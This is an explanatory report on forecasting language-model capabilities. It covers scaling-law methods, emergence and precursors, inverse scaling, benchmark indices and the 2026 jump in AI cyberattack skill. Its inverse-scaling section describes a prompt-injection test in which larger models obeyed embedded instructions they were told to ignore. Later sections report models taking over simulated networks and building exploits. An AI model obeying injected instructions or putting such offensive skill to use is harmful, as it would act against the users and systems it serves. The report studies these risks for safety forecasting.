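The big loss comes at the third stage, where the wrong options enter the calculation. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. It is scored as correct if the three wrong options have 20% each, but not if one of them has 55%. A forecaster therefore also has to predict the probability of each wrong option, which can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct option.

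Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. The Brier score doesn't solve it either, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option on every question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, which gives some hope for this approach, but they did not test whether such trends extrapolate.

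This explanation applies only to multiple-choice tests. Most dangerous tasks, such as writing an exploit for a software flaw, have no listed options. They are hard to forecast mainly because, as the previous section described, a small error in the forecast for each step becomes a large error for the whole task.

### Regular and irregular trends

Researchers disagree about how often the two-step method works. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell with scale, changed direction or jumped.

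They also found that trends depended on choices a forecaster might consider harmless, such as which text to measure loss on. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on the RedPajama text collection did better at a given loss than models trained on another collection, C4, when the team measured loss on C4 text. The order reversed when the team measured loss on computer code. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction with scale in one research group's models but followed a clean trend in another's. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences.

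The 39% comes from one set of models, so the share could differ in other sets. Some apparent irregularity also comes from limited data. In one group's results, a test called BoolQ showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend appeared over a wider range.

A team at Apple was more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and left out the intermediate step. They rescaled each multiple-choice score so that guessing counts as 0, called the result $Q$, and fitted it directly to the training computation $C$:

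$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

The team then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those used for the fit. In their comparison of methods, their average error was about 2% of the score, against 6% to 7% for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute those larger errors to mistakes in the first step growing in the second. Their separate breakdown of all twelve tests gives a higher average error of 4.7%, with the largest error, 13%, on a programming test.

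The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe and data mix fixed, and fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. Their formula therefore describes how a skill grows after it has appeared. The formula also depends on the data. When they trained models on general web text alone, scores in mathematics and programming fell to chance. OpenAI's best-known forecast was also of a skill that smaller models already had. Before finishing GPT-4, the company predicted the model's success rate on short programming problems by extrapolating from models trained with a thousandth of the computation.

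By October 2026, the argument had partly shifted to how carefully researchers run their small experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with 268 million. The quality of the fit depended mostly on hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training. When the team tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were harder to tune. Only 8% of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Poor tuning may explain some earlier reports that small experiments are unreliable.

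Better tuning improves the prediction of loss, but a developer still has to predict skill from loss. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that extends Du and colleagues' result from models of different sizes to models of different designs. A developer can use this finding to compare two designs with little compute, but not to locate a threshold that no model has reached.

Measuring something closer to the skill is another way to improve the second step. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models an expert's written solution to each problem and recorded how well they predicted it, token by token. A model that can't solve a problem may still give a high probability to the crucial steps when it sees the solution so far. The team computed averages of the form

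$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

where $m_t$ measures agreement with the expert at token $t$, and $w_t$ gives some tokens more influence. For example, $m_t$ could record whether the expert's token was the model's first choice, and $w_t$ could be larger for rare words. Ten measures and eight weightings gave 80 such averages.

On 18 reasoning models and six difficult tests, loss on general web text ranked the models poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.36. The single average that performed best on other tests reached 0.54, and a learned combination of all 80 averages reached 0.81. Within a training run, these measures extrapolated accuracy across an 18-fold increase in computation with about half the error of existing methods. An advantage of Patel and colleagues' method for dangerous skills is that the model can be tested without having to produce a solution, since it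 only reads one. But the developer would have to obtain expert solutions to dangerous problems and keep them secure.

### Fine-tuning small models to find the threshold

When all existing models score at chance, there is no trend to fit the curves above to. A warning would be most useful at this stage, because nobody could yet misuse the skill. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned on a task rose above chance at a higher loss, so weaker models that would otherwise fail could show the skill. More fine-tuning examples raised that loss further. The researchers used this pattern to estimate the loss at which models without fine-tuning would rise above chance.

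1. Take saved copies of a small model from different points in its training, so that they cover a range of losses. All of them should score near chance when the prompt contains only a few worked examples.
2. Fine-tune each copy on varying amounts of data for the task, down to a few hundred examples, and test the results.
3. Describe the scores with a bent line, $\text{score} = A\max(E - L, 0) + B$. The score stays at a floor $B$ until the loss $L$ falls to $E$, the point of emergence, and then climbs with slope $A$.
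4. Let the bend depend on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$, through $E(D) = k(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C$, and fit all the constants together.
5. Set $D$ to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting $E$ is the forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

Suppose, with invented values, that $k = 0.02$, $\alpha = 1.5$ and $C = 1.7$. The formula then predicts that the skill emerges at a loss of 2.06 with 1,000 fine-tuning examples and 1.90 with 100. For a prompt with five examples, it predicts a loss of 1.74, which a scaling law can convert into a model size.

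Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formula to the 3-billion-parameter model and checked its predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. They used four tests: MMLU, GSM8K (math word problems), CommonsenseQA, and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). On all four, the predicted loss at which the skill emerged was within 0.1 of the true value. To find out how early a forecast could be made, they then removed the most advanced copies of the small model from the fit. On MMLU, the forecast still worked when the first model to show the skill had used 4.3 times as much training computation as the best model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

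A tolerance of 0.1 is fairly generous. Under the Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by 0.1 takes about 2.3 times the computation when starting from the first section's smaller model (loss 2.53), and almost nine times when starting from its larger one (loss 2.13). These figures are only a rough guide, because losses are not comparable across model families. Many of the actual errors were also well below 0.1. Still, a forecast could count as a success even if its estimate of the computation needed was several times too high or too low.

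Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems called APPS. Even the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of them. The method predicted that the skill would emerge at around 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The team couldn't check this because they had no larger model trained on the same data.

The researchers don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that further training would have brought, or reveal a skill the model already had. The difference matters for safety. If a small model can do something dangerous after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, it already has the capability, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can use that capability. The fine-tuned score is therefore evidence about the risk from the current model as well as the abilities of the next one.

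A lead of two to four times in computation is too short for a developer whose next model will use ten times as much as the current one. Tasks that combine many skills, such as working as an agent on a computer network, may also respond less to fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

### When larger models do worse

So far, the forecasts have assumed that a skill either stays flat or improves as models grow. Under inverse scaling, larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, collected examples through a public contest and tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training computation spanned five orders of magnitude. They received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. People agreed with the answer keys on at least 98% of the examples they checked, so the tasks were not trick questions.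 The team proposed four causes:

- Larger models rely more on memorised text than on the prompt. When the instructions are to repeat a sentence exactly and it contains a spelling mistake, they are more likely to correct it.
- They imitate faulty patterns in their training text, including common errors of logic.
- They do an easier task that resembles the real one. In a test called NeQA, contestants inserted "not" into ordinary questions, and larger models tended to answer the original question.
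- They follow misleading examples. In one task, every example in the prompt showed a good bet that won or a bad bet that lost. The model then had to judge a bet whose outcome did not match its odds.

Inverse scaling is hard to forecast because the decline doesn't always continue. On several of the winning tasks, scores fell and then rose again in Google's largest PaLM models, giving a U shape. NeQA suggests how this can happen. A small model that hasn't learned the facts answers at random and scores 50% on questions with two options. A medium model has learned the facts but doesn't account for the "not" in the question, so it scores below 50%. A large model that has learned the facts and accounts for the "not" scores well. Extrapolating from the small and medium models would wrongly predict a further decline, and no logistic curve can fit all three because it never changes direction.

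Performance can also improve with model size at first and then get worse in the largest models. This happened on one winning task, which tested prompt injection, where text that a model is processing contains instructions it should not obey. The prompt told the model to ignore any later instructions, and then included one. A developer with only small models would have concluded that increasing model size was fixing the weakness.

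McKenzie and colleagues rewarded people for finding tasks on which larger models score worse, so their contest doesn't measure how common such tasks are. But the results show that a falling score on a dangerous task is weak evidence that larger models will be safe. Before trusting the trend, a developer needs to find out why the score is falling, for instance by checking whether the wrong answers would be right for an easier version of the task.

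### Hidden progress within a training run

A model's internal workings can improve before its scores do. Baherwani and colleagues' experiment in the previous section was consistent with this, since adding a few attention patterns to a failing model recovered most of the skill. A measurable change that comes before a capability and can warn of it is called a precursor.

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, searched for precursors in small transformers trained on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as adding binary numbers and finding the shortest path through a network. On six of the tasks, the loss changed little over a large range of training computation and then fell quickly. The team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal numbers as input, to detect the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would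 use, such as the carry from one digit to the next when adding. Probes could detect carries for the early digits while the loss was still flat.

To check that the models used this information, the team removed it. In a trained model that added 16-digit binary numbers, removing the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random component of the same internal numbers had almost no effect. Removing another intermediate result, the next digit of the first number, made no difference in the 16-digit model but raised the loss to 0.79 in the 32-digit one.

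Naidu and colleagues knew what to look for because people had written down the algorithm. Many of the signals faded after the loss fell, so a developer who probed only the finished model would have missed them. Naidu and colleagues also did not use the signals to predict when the loss would fall.

### An alarm for induction heads

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used a precursor to forecast when a skill would appear, with a date, an interval and a measured false-alarm rate. The skill was copying a repeated pattern, as in Baherwani and colleagues' number task. Transformers do this with attention heads called induction heads. If a text contains the name "Vogel Karsten" and later "Vogel" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Karsten" as the next word.

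Predicting "Karsten" after the second "Vogel" takes two layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head records at each position which token came just before, so the record at "Karsten" is "Vogel". In the later layer, the induction head starts from the second "Vogel", finds the position whose record is "Vogel", and copies the token there, "Karsten". The previous-token head has to form first, which makes it a natural precursor of the induction head.

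Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on an artificial language in which passages sometimes recur. The warning signal was a previous-token score of at least 0.10 in a first-layer head. Howe counted the skill as present once the model predicted repeated text better than new text by a fixed margin at two checks in a row. The skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

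The alarm times ranked the runs almost perfectly by when they would learn to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to that point. An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it was happening. Forecasters therefore need to report the lead as well as the correlation.

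Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn the skill. Ten were trained on a version of the language without repeated passages, and five had only one layer. None set off the alarm. These runs are necessary because an alarm that always goes off eventually would also go off before every case where a model learns the skill.

For the blind tests, Howe fixed the forecasting rule publicly before training the new models.

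| New models | Forecast for the skill | Runs inside the forecast interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same set-up, 15 seeds kept out of the calibration (not blind) | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 15 of 15 |
| Wider model, repeated passages less frequent | Same | 10 of 10 |
| Different artificial language | Same | 9 of 10 |
| Different learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

The rule changed before the last test because Howe had found that the lead time between the alarm and the skill's emergence varied with the training settings. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size (the amount of text in each training step) made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, though, the alarm came at a fairly stable fraction of the time to emergence, with a median of 0.843.

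The new rule is more general but much less precise. If the alarm goes off at step 5,500, the rule predicts that the skill will appear between steps 6,105 and 7,480, an interval of 1,375 steps. In the original 30 runs, the earliest and latest emergence were only 1,750 steps apart. Five successes out of five with such a wide interval are therefore weaker evidence than the ten out of ten in the first blind test.

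Howe then built a "trap" language to trigger false alarms. In the original language, the next token depended only on the current one, so the previous token helped only with spotting repeats. In the trap language, the previous token also helped to predict ordinary text, so previous-token heads formed even without repeated passages. The alarm went off in all ten runs that could not learn to copy.

Requiring a second sign at the same check, a slight improvement in copying, fixed the problem. The combined alarm gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs, and it perfectly ranked the ten normal runs by when the skill emerged, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Neither sign was reliable alone. In the original language, early changes in copying had shown almost no correlation (-0.03) with when the skill emerged.

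Counting the correct alarm for each language, Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. If the runs are independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. In seven series of public models from the Pythia and OLMo families, the precursor also never came after the skill, and one OLMo model formed the previous-token head before it could copy. These models can't be used to test the timing forecasts, however, because developers saved too few copies during training and published only one run for each set-up.

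### Harmful skills in leading models

For most dangerous skills, nobody knows what the precursor is. Induction heads are among the best-understood mechanisms in language models, but even for them the alarm failed when the precursor had another use. A skill such as planning a cyberattack probably shares most of its parts with ordinary programming, which would make false alarms a serious problem. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models grow.

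Calibration is also harder for a leading developer. Howe could train dozens of small models on a single graphics card. A company with one run of its largest model has no similar runs in which the skill failed to appear, so it can't measure false alarms at that size. Howe suggests building a library of models that are blocked from learning a skill, for example by removing the training data it requires. A company could afford this for small models, but it would still have to assume that an alarm calibrated on them works for a large one.

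That assumption is risky. In earlier experiments on networks that memorise their data long before they generalise, Howe found that the alarm that best controlled false alarms under ordinary training stopped giving useful warning when the training method changed. Training methods nearly always change with a new generation of models.

Pre-training forecasts also leave out reinforcement learning and other later training, which can shift test scores substantially, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out. Some evidence suggests that developers can forecast the effects of reinforcement learning too. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's pre-training loss strongly predicts its success rate after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The loss predicted success rates after a large amount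 of reinforcement learning more closely than it predicted them before reinforcement learning began. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to performance early in training and extended it. In a run that took 100,000 hours of processor time, the extended curve closely matched the final performance.

The hard part is predicting where improvement will stop. Suppose that the gain after computation $C$ is $G/(1 + M/C)$, where $G$ is the final gain and $M$ is the computation needed to reach half of it. After 50 units of computation, a method with $G = 60$ points and $M = 1{,}000$ has gained 2.9 points, and a method with $G = 30$ and $M = 500$ has gained 2.7. Ordinary noise in the scores would hide this difference, although the first method will eventually gain twice as much as the second. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*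 likewise notes that only very long runs reliably identify the ceiling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* also found that methods that look better with little computation can do worse with a lot.

Because checking such forecasts at full scale is expensive, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) outlines a systematic test of its predictions at ten times the computation used for fitting, but only a single large run at a hundred times.

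These curves also describe skills that the developer is deliberately training and measuring. A model trained with reinforcement learning to repair software may also get better at attacking it, and the curve for repairs won't show how quickly. The developer would need to test attacks separately on copies of the model saved throughout that training, and see enough successes to fit a trend.

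## Trends across released models and the 2026 jump in cyberattack skill

Most of the forecasts in the previous section depend on training runs that only the developer can see. Governments, software companies and other outsiders usually have only the test scores of released models. They can plot these scores against release dates and extend the line, but a single test rarely stays useful long enough to show a trend. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". A test is saturated when the best models score about as high as anyone can, so it no longer distinguishes between them.

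### One scale from many tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into one long-running scale. The team, from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). Their formula is the first section's standard model of a test, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

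$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ is high if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, and low if they range from easy to hard.

A fitting program then adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

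Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1.0, a hard one has a difficulty of 2.5, and both have a slope of 4. The best available model starts at 1.5 and gains 0.55 a year.

| Year | Capability | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 88% | 2% |
| 1 | 2.05 | 99% | 14% |
| 2 | 2.60 | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | 3.15 | 100% | 93% |

Progress would seem to have stopped after the first year if researchers used only the easy test, and to have been slight at first and then surged if they used only the hard one. Because some models have taken both tests, researchers can compare an old model that took only the easy test with a new one that took only the hard test.

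In the real data, GPT-4 scored 1.60 on the scale, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The method uses no information about release dates or computation, so the fit did not assume the roughly linear trend over time.

To make the units easier to interpret, the team compared them with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a chosen success rate. A gain of 0.55 units corresponded to tasks about 7.6 times as long, or a doubling roughly every four months.

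### What the straight line assumes

Extending the line for three years gave a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. The forecast assumes that computation, research and everything else behind past progress will keep advancing at the same combined pace. Ho and colleagues note that this assumption could fail if growth in computation slows or if AI systems speed up AI research. The interval around 0.55 covers uncertainty about the past slope, not the chance that the slope will change.

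The trend has probably changed once already. When the team fitted the line only to models released before September 2024, it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after the start of October was a reasoning model, a type trained to work through a problem before answering. The researchers chose the September cutoff because it was about the worst possible moment for a forecast, so the small error is fairly encouraging.

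They also built a detector for such changes. It fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and raises an alarm if the second is at least twice as steep as the first. In simulations with moderate noise, it caught a doubling within two or three months, but also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the detector caught every one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real.

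Another assumption is that one number can describe a model. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A model can therefore be better in one field than its overall score suggests. Ho and colleagues propose scales with several dimensions as future work.

Few forecasts of this kind have reached their target dates, so little is known about how often they are right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, lists the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

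### Predicting help to an attacker from benchmark scores

A capability score does not measure danger, which also depends on what people could do without the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring harmful uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do harm when a model helps. Their measure is a ratio,

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

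so $U = 5$ means that people do five times as well with the model. The people without it may still use search engines and other ordinary tools.

An uplift study can take months, by which time the developer may have released another model. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest estimating $U$ by regression on public benchmark scores,

$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \ldots + \beta_n BM_n$$

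where each $BM$ is a score and each $\beta$ is a weight learned from past studies. For cyberattacks, the scores might come from tests of general programming and of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Developers would run a new human study only as a spot check, or if the estimate passed a set threshold.

There is hardly any data for fitting the proposed regression, though the proposal is sensible. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of public studies contains nine values of $U$, from 0.94 to 2.5, all for tasks related to biological threats. The one cybersecurity study, with 62 volunteers, reported no significant effect and published no ratio. Repeated measurements also differ. For drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an uplift of 2.1, while a later study gave 1.5 for the same model. That difference is more than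 a third of the range the regression would have to explain.

The formula causes two further problems. If people can't do a task at all without the model, the denominator is zero and $U$ is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite $U$ as a warning flag, but a regression can't fit it. Once a benchmark is saturated, its score stops rising, so the estimated uplift stops rising too, even if the next model is more capable.

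### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company was concerned about the model's skill at cyberattacks, so it gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. This programme was called Project Glasswing.

Developers already regarded cyberattacks as a major risk. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tracked models' cyberattack skill since 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all published cyber test results for their models. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) notes that models had shown sophisticated cyber skills throughout 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6 brought a notable jump in February 2026. In Ganguli's terms, researchers already had cyberattacks in mind and had written tests for them.

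*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that it did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that the model's attack skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Outsiders can't check this, and the boundary between security training and coding training is blurred, since finding and repairing faults is part of ordinary programming. But if the claim is broadly right, developers can't keep a model from becoming good at attacks simply by leaving security exercises out of its training, and forecasters should watch general progress in coding as well as scores on cyber tests.

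*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level exercises, in which a model must find and use a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

AISI also tested models on a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that the model has to take over. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment.

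These networks were easier targets than many real ones because no defenders responded to the attack and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that its success against well-defended ones was unknown. Performance was still improving when the model reached its limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

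AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) tracks the length of the cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, a 2.8-fold increase per year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, a 5.9-fold increase per year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

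It is hard to say how large the jump was, because the tests had become too easy. Only six tasks in this set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

### Seven months ahead of trend

Some observers thought Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and had launched without leading to a catastrophe. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* examined the public evidence by applying a version of Ho and colleagues' method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building.

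On the resulting index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, while the old trend implied a model that good around November 2026, and plausibly at any time from July 2026 to May 2027. The two models' intervals overlap slightly, but the evidence that Mythos Preview was early is fairly strong.

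Epoch AI found two reasons for the disagreement. Testers had evaluated two versions of Mythos Preview. An internal copy from partway through development was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version released in April was much stronger. AISI saw the same pattern. In its later tests, a newer copy of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10, but ten attempts are too few to rank the two models on that range, because two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

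The other reason was that some tests had become too easy to separate the strongest models. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of exercises taken from hacking competitions. GPT-5.5 could look equal to Mythos Preview on a test where both scored near the top. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's abilities when Anthropic released it. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which do separate the two models clearly, came out later.

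Epoch AI drew its trend partly with tests that nobody had in March, which weakens the figure of 7 months as a measure of forecasting error. The figure measures how early the model was in hindsight. A forecaster at the time would have had a less precise trend and probably a wider interval.

### Building exploits and finding flaws

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it. Epoch AI's index shows a clear jump, but it is mainly evidence about exploit building. No unsaturated public benchmark existed for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI turned to real disclosures and counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview. The total exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and by 262% in May.

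However, the companies were also searching much harder. Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model. A company that searched 3.6 times as much with no better tool could find up to 3.6 times as many flaws, which would match the whole increase in May. To separate skill from effort, somebody would have to give an older model the same budget and code.

Users' reports are mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but said that it had found no new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in less than three weeks. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already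 picked out is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

The most sceptical assessment came from the lead maintainer of curl, a code library for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and reported four that were not real, and the maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier AI tools had. But those tools had already searched curl, so Mythos Preview may have found little because few flaws were left. The result shows that the earlier tools were good, but it is little evidence of how Mythos Preview would compare with them on code that none had searched.

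Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it reported fewer false flaws and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Being able to build exploits helps a model avoid false reports, because a working exploit confirms that the flaw is real.

### From a modest gain to a working attack

Seven months of progress can be enough to make a company withhold a product. One step in capability can have uneven effects, as a comparison of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, shows. The figures come from Anthropic, Cheng and colleagues, and AISI.

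| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 67% | 83% |
| "The Last Ones": average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| "The Last Ones": complete takeovers in 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |
| ExploitGym: working exploits for the intended flaw, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: flaws that gave the highest level of control, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

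In CyberGym, the model has to show that a flaw exists, which Opus 4.6 could usually do. In ExploitGym and ExploitBench, it has to turn the flaw into an attack that runs the attacker's own code. ExploitBench divides this into 16 separately checked capabilities. Cheng and colleagues found that every model could at least trigger the flaws, and models from Opus 4.6 onwards could also get part of the way to an exploit. No other model completed an exploit in the standard set-up, although one did so on 2 of the 41 flaws with a company's private tools. A developer who tested only for complete exploits would have seen Opus 4.6 score zero on ExploitBench and missed its partial progress.

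The formula behind the combined scale explains some of this. At the general rate of 0.55 units a year, used here for illustration because cyber skill has its own scale, capability rises by 0.32 units in seven months. On the hard test in the earlier example, a model at 1.5 scores 1.8%, and one at 1.82 scores 6.2%. An attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts rises from 30% to 72%. A gain of a few points on a benchmark can therefore turn a tool that usually fails an attacker into one that usually works.

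The same thing happens when results are measured in money. Cheng and colleagues had models steal simulated funds from 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. Mythos Preview took $35 million. That was $15 million more than the next best model, mostly because only Mythos Preview broke into all 12 contracts. When a few targets hold most of the money, one more success can change the total more than many small improvements.

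Reliability also determines who can use a model's skill. When a model's exploits nearly always fail, only an expert can pick out the promising attempts and finish them by hand, but once they often work, somebody with little training can use them directly. Cheng and colleagues expected models at this level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, and expected that building exploits would then take much less expertise.

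Developers could in principle have located this threshold beforehand by deciding what level of success would change the risk and building a test that measured the steps towards it. ExploitBench is such a test, but it came out about a month too late.

### One step or a faster trend

A single early model could mean that progress had jumped once and would continue at its old pace, or that the pace had increased. Seven months later, the best models would still be 7 months ahead of the old trend if there had been a single jump. If the pace had doubled, they would be 14 months ahead and their lead would be growing. AISI wrote in May that it could not tell which had happened.

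Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the report of test results published with the model, examined whether general capability had begun to improve faster. The company built its own version of the Epoch index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Like Ho and colleagues, it compared the slope of the trend before and after a breakpoint. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on which of the last three models served as the breakpoint. The higher figure is weak evidence of a lasting change because, with the latest breakpoint, the second line rests on only two models. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough to match Mythos Preview's capability, which made the model's score uncertain.

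The company attributed the bend to advances by its human researchers and said that AI had given them little help, but it kept the details secret. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, offered a different explanation in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026). The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was almost exactly on the old line, which suggested to him that Mythos Preview was above the line because it was a larger model.

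If model size caused the jump, it is stronger evidence that forecasts based on release dates are unreliable than that the skills were unpredictable. Those forecasts only work if developers increase scale at a steady rate. When a company moves early to a much larger model, that model will exceed the forecast for its release date even if its skills match a forecast based on scale. Anthropic knew the size of the model it was training, but outsiders forecasting from release dates did not.

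Later releases suggest that the jump was a lasting step up. Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.8, released in May, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better at cyber tasks. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack exercises from the security company Irregular, Epoch AI lists 16.6% for Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's general index in July, slightly above Claude Fable 5's 161. It was the first Opus model on the higher trend line that began with Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had brought that level of general capability to its cheaper series within about three months. The top scores are too close together to show whether the pace is also faster.

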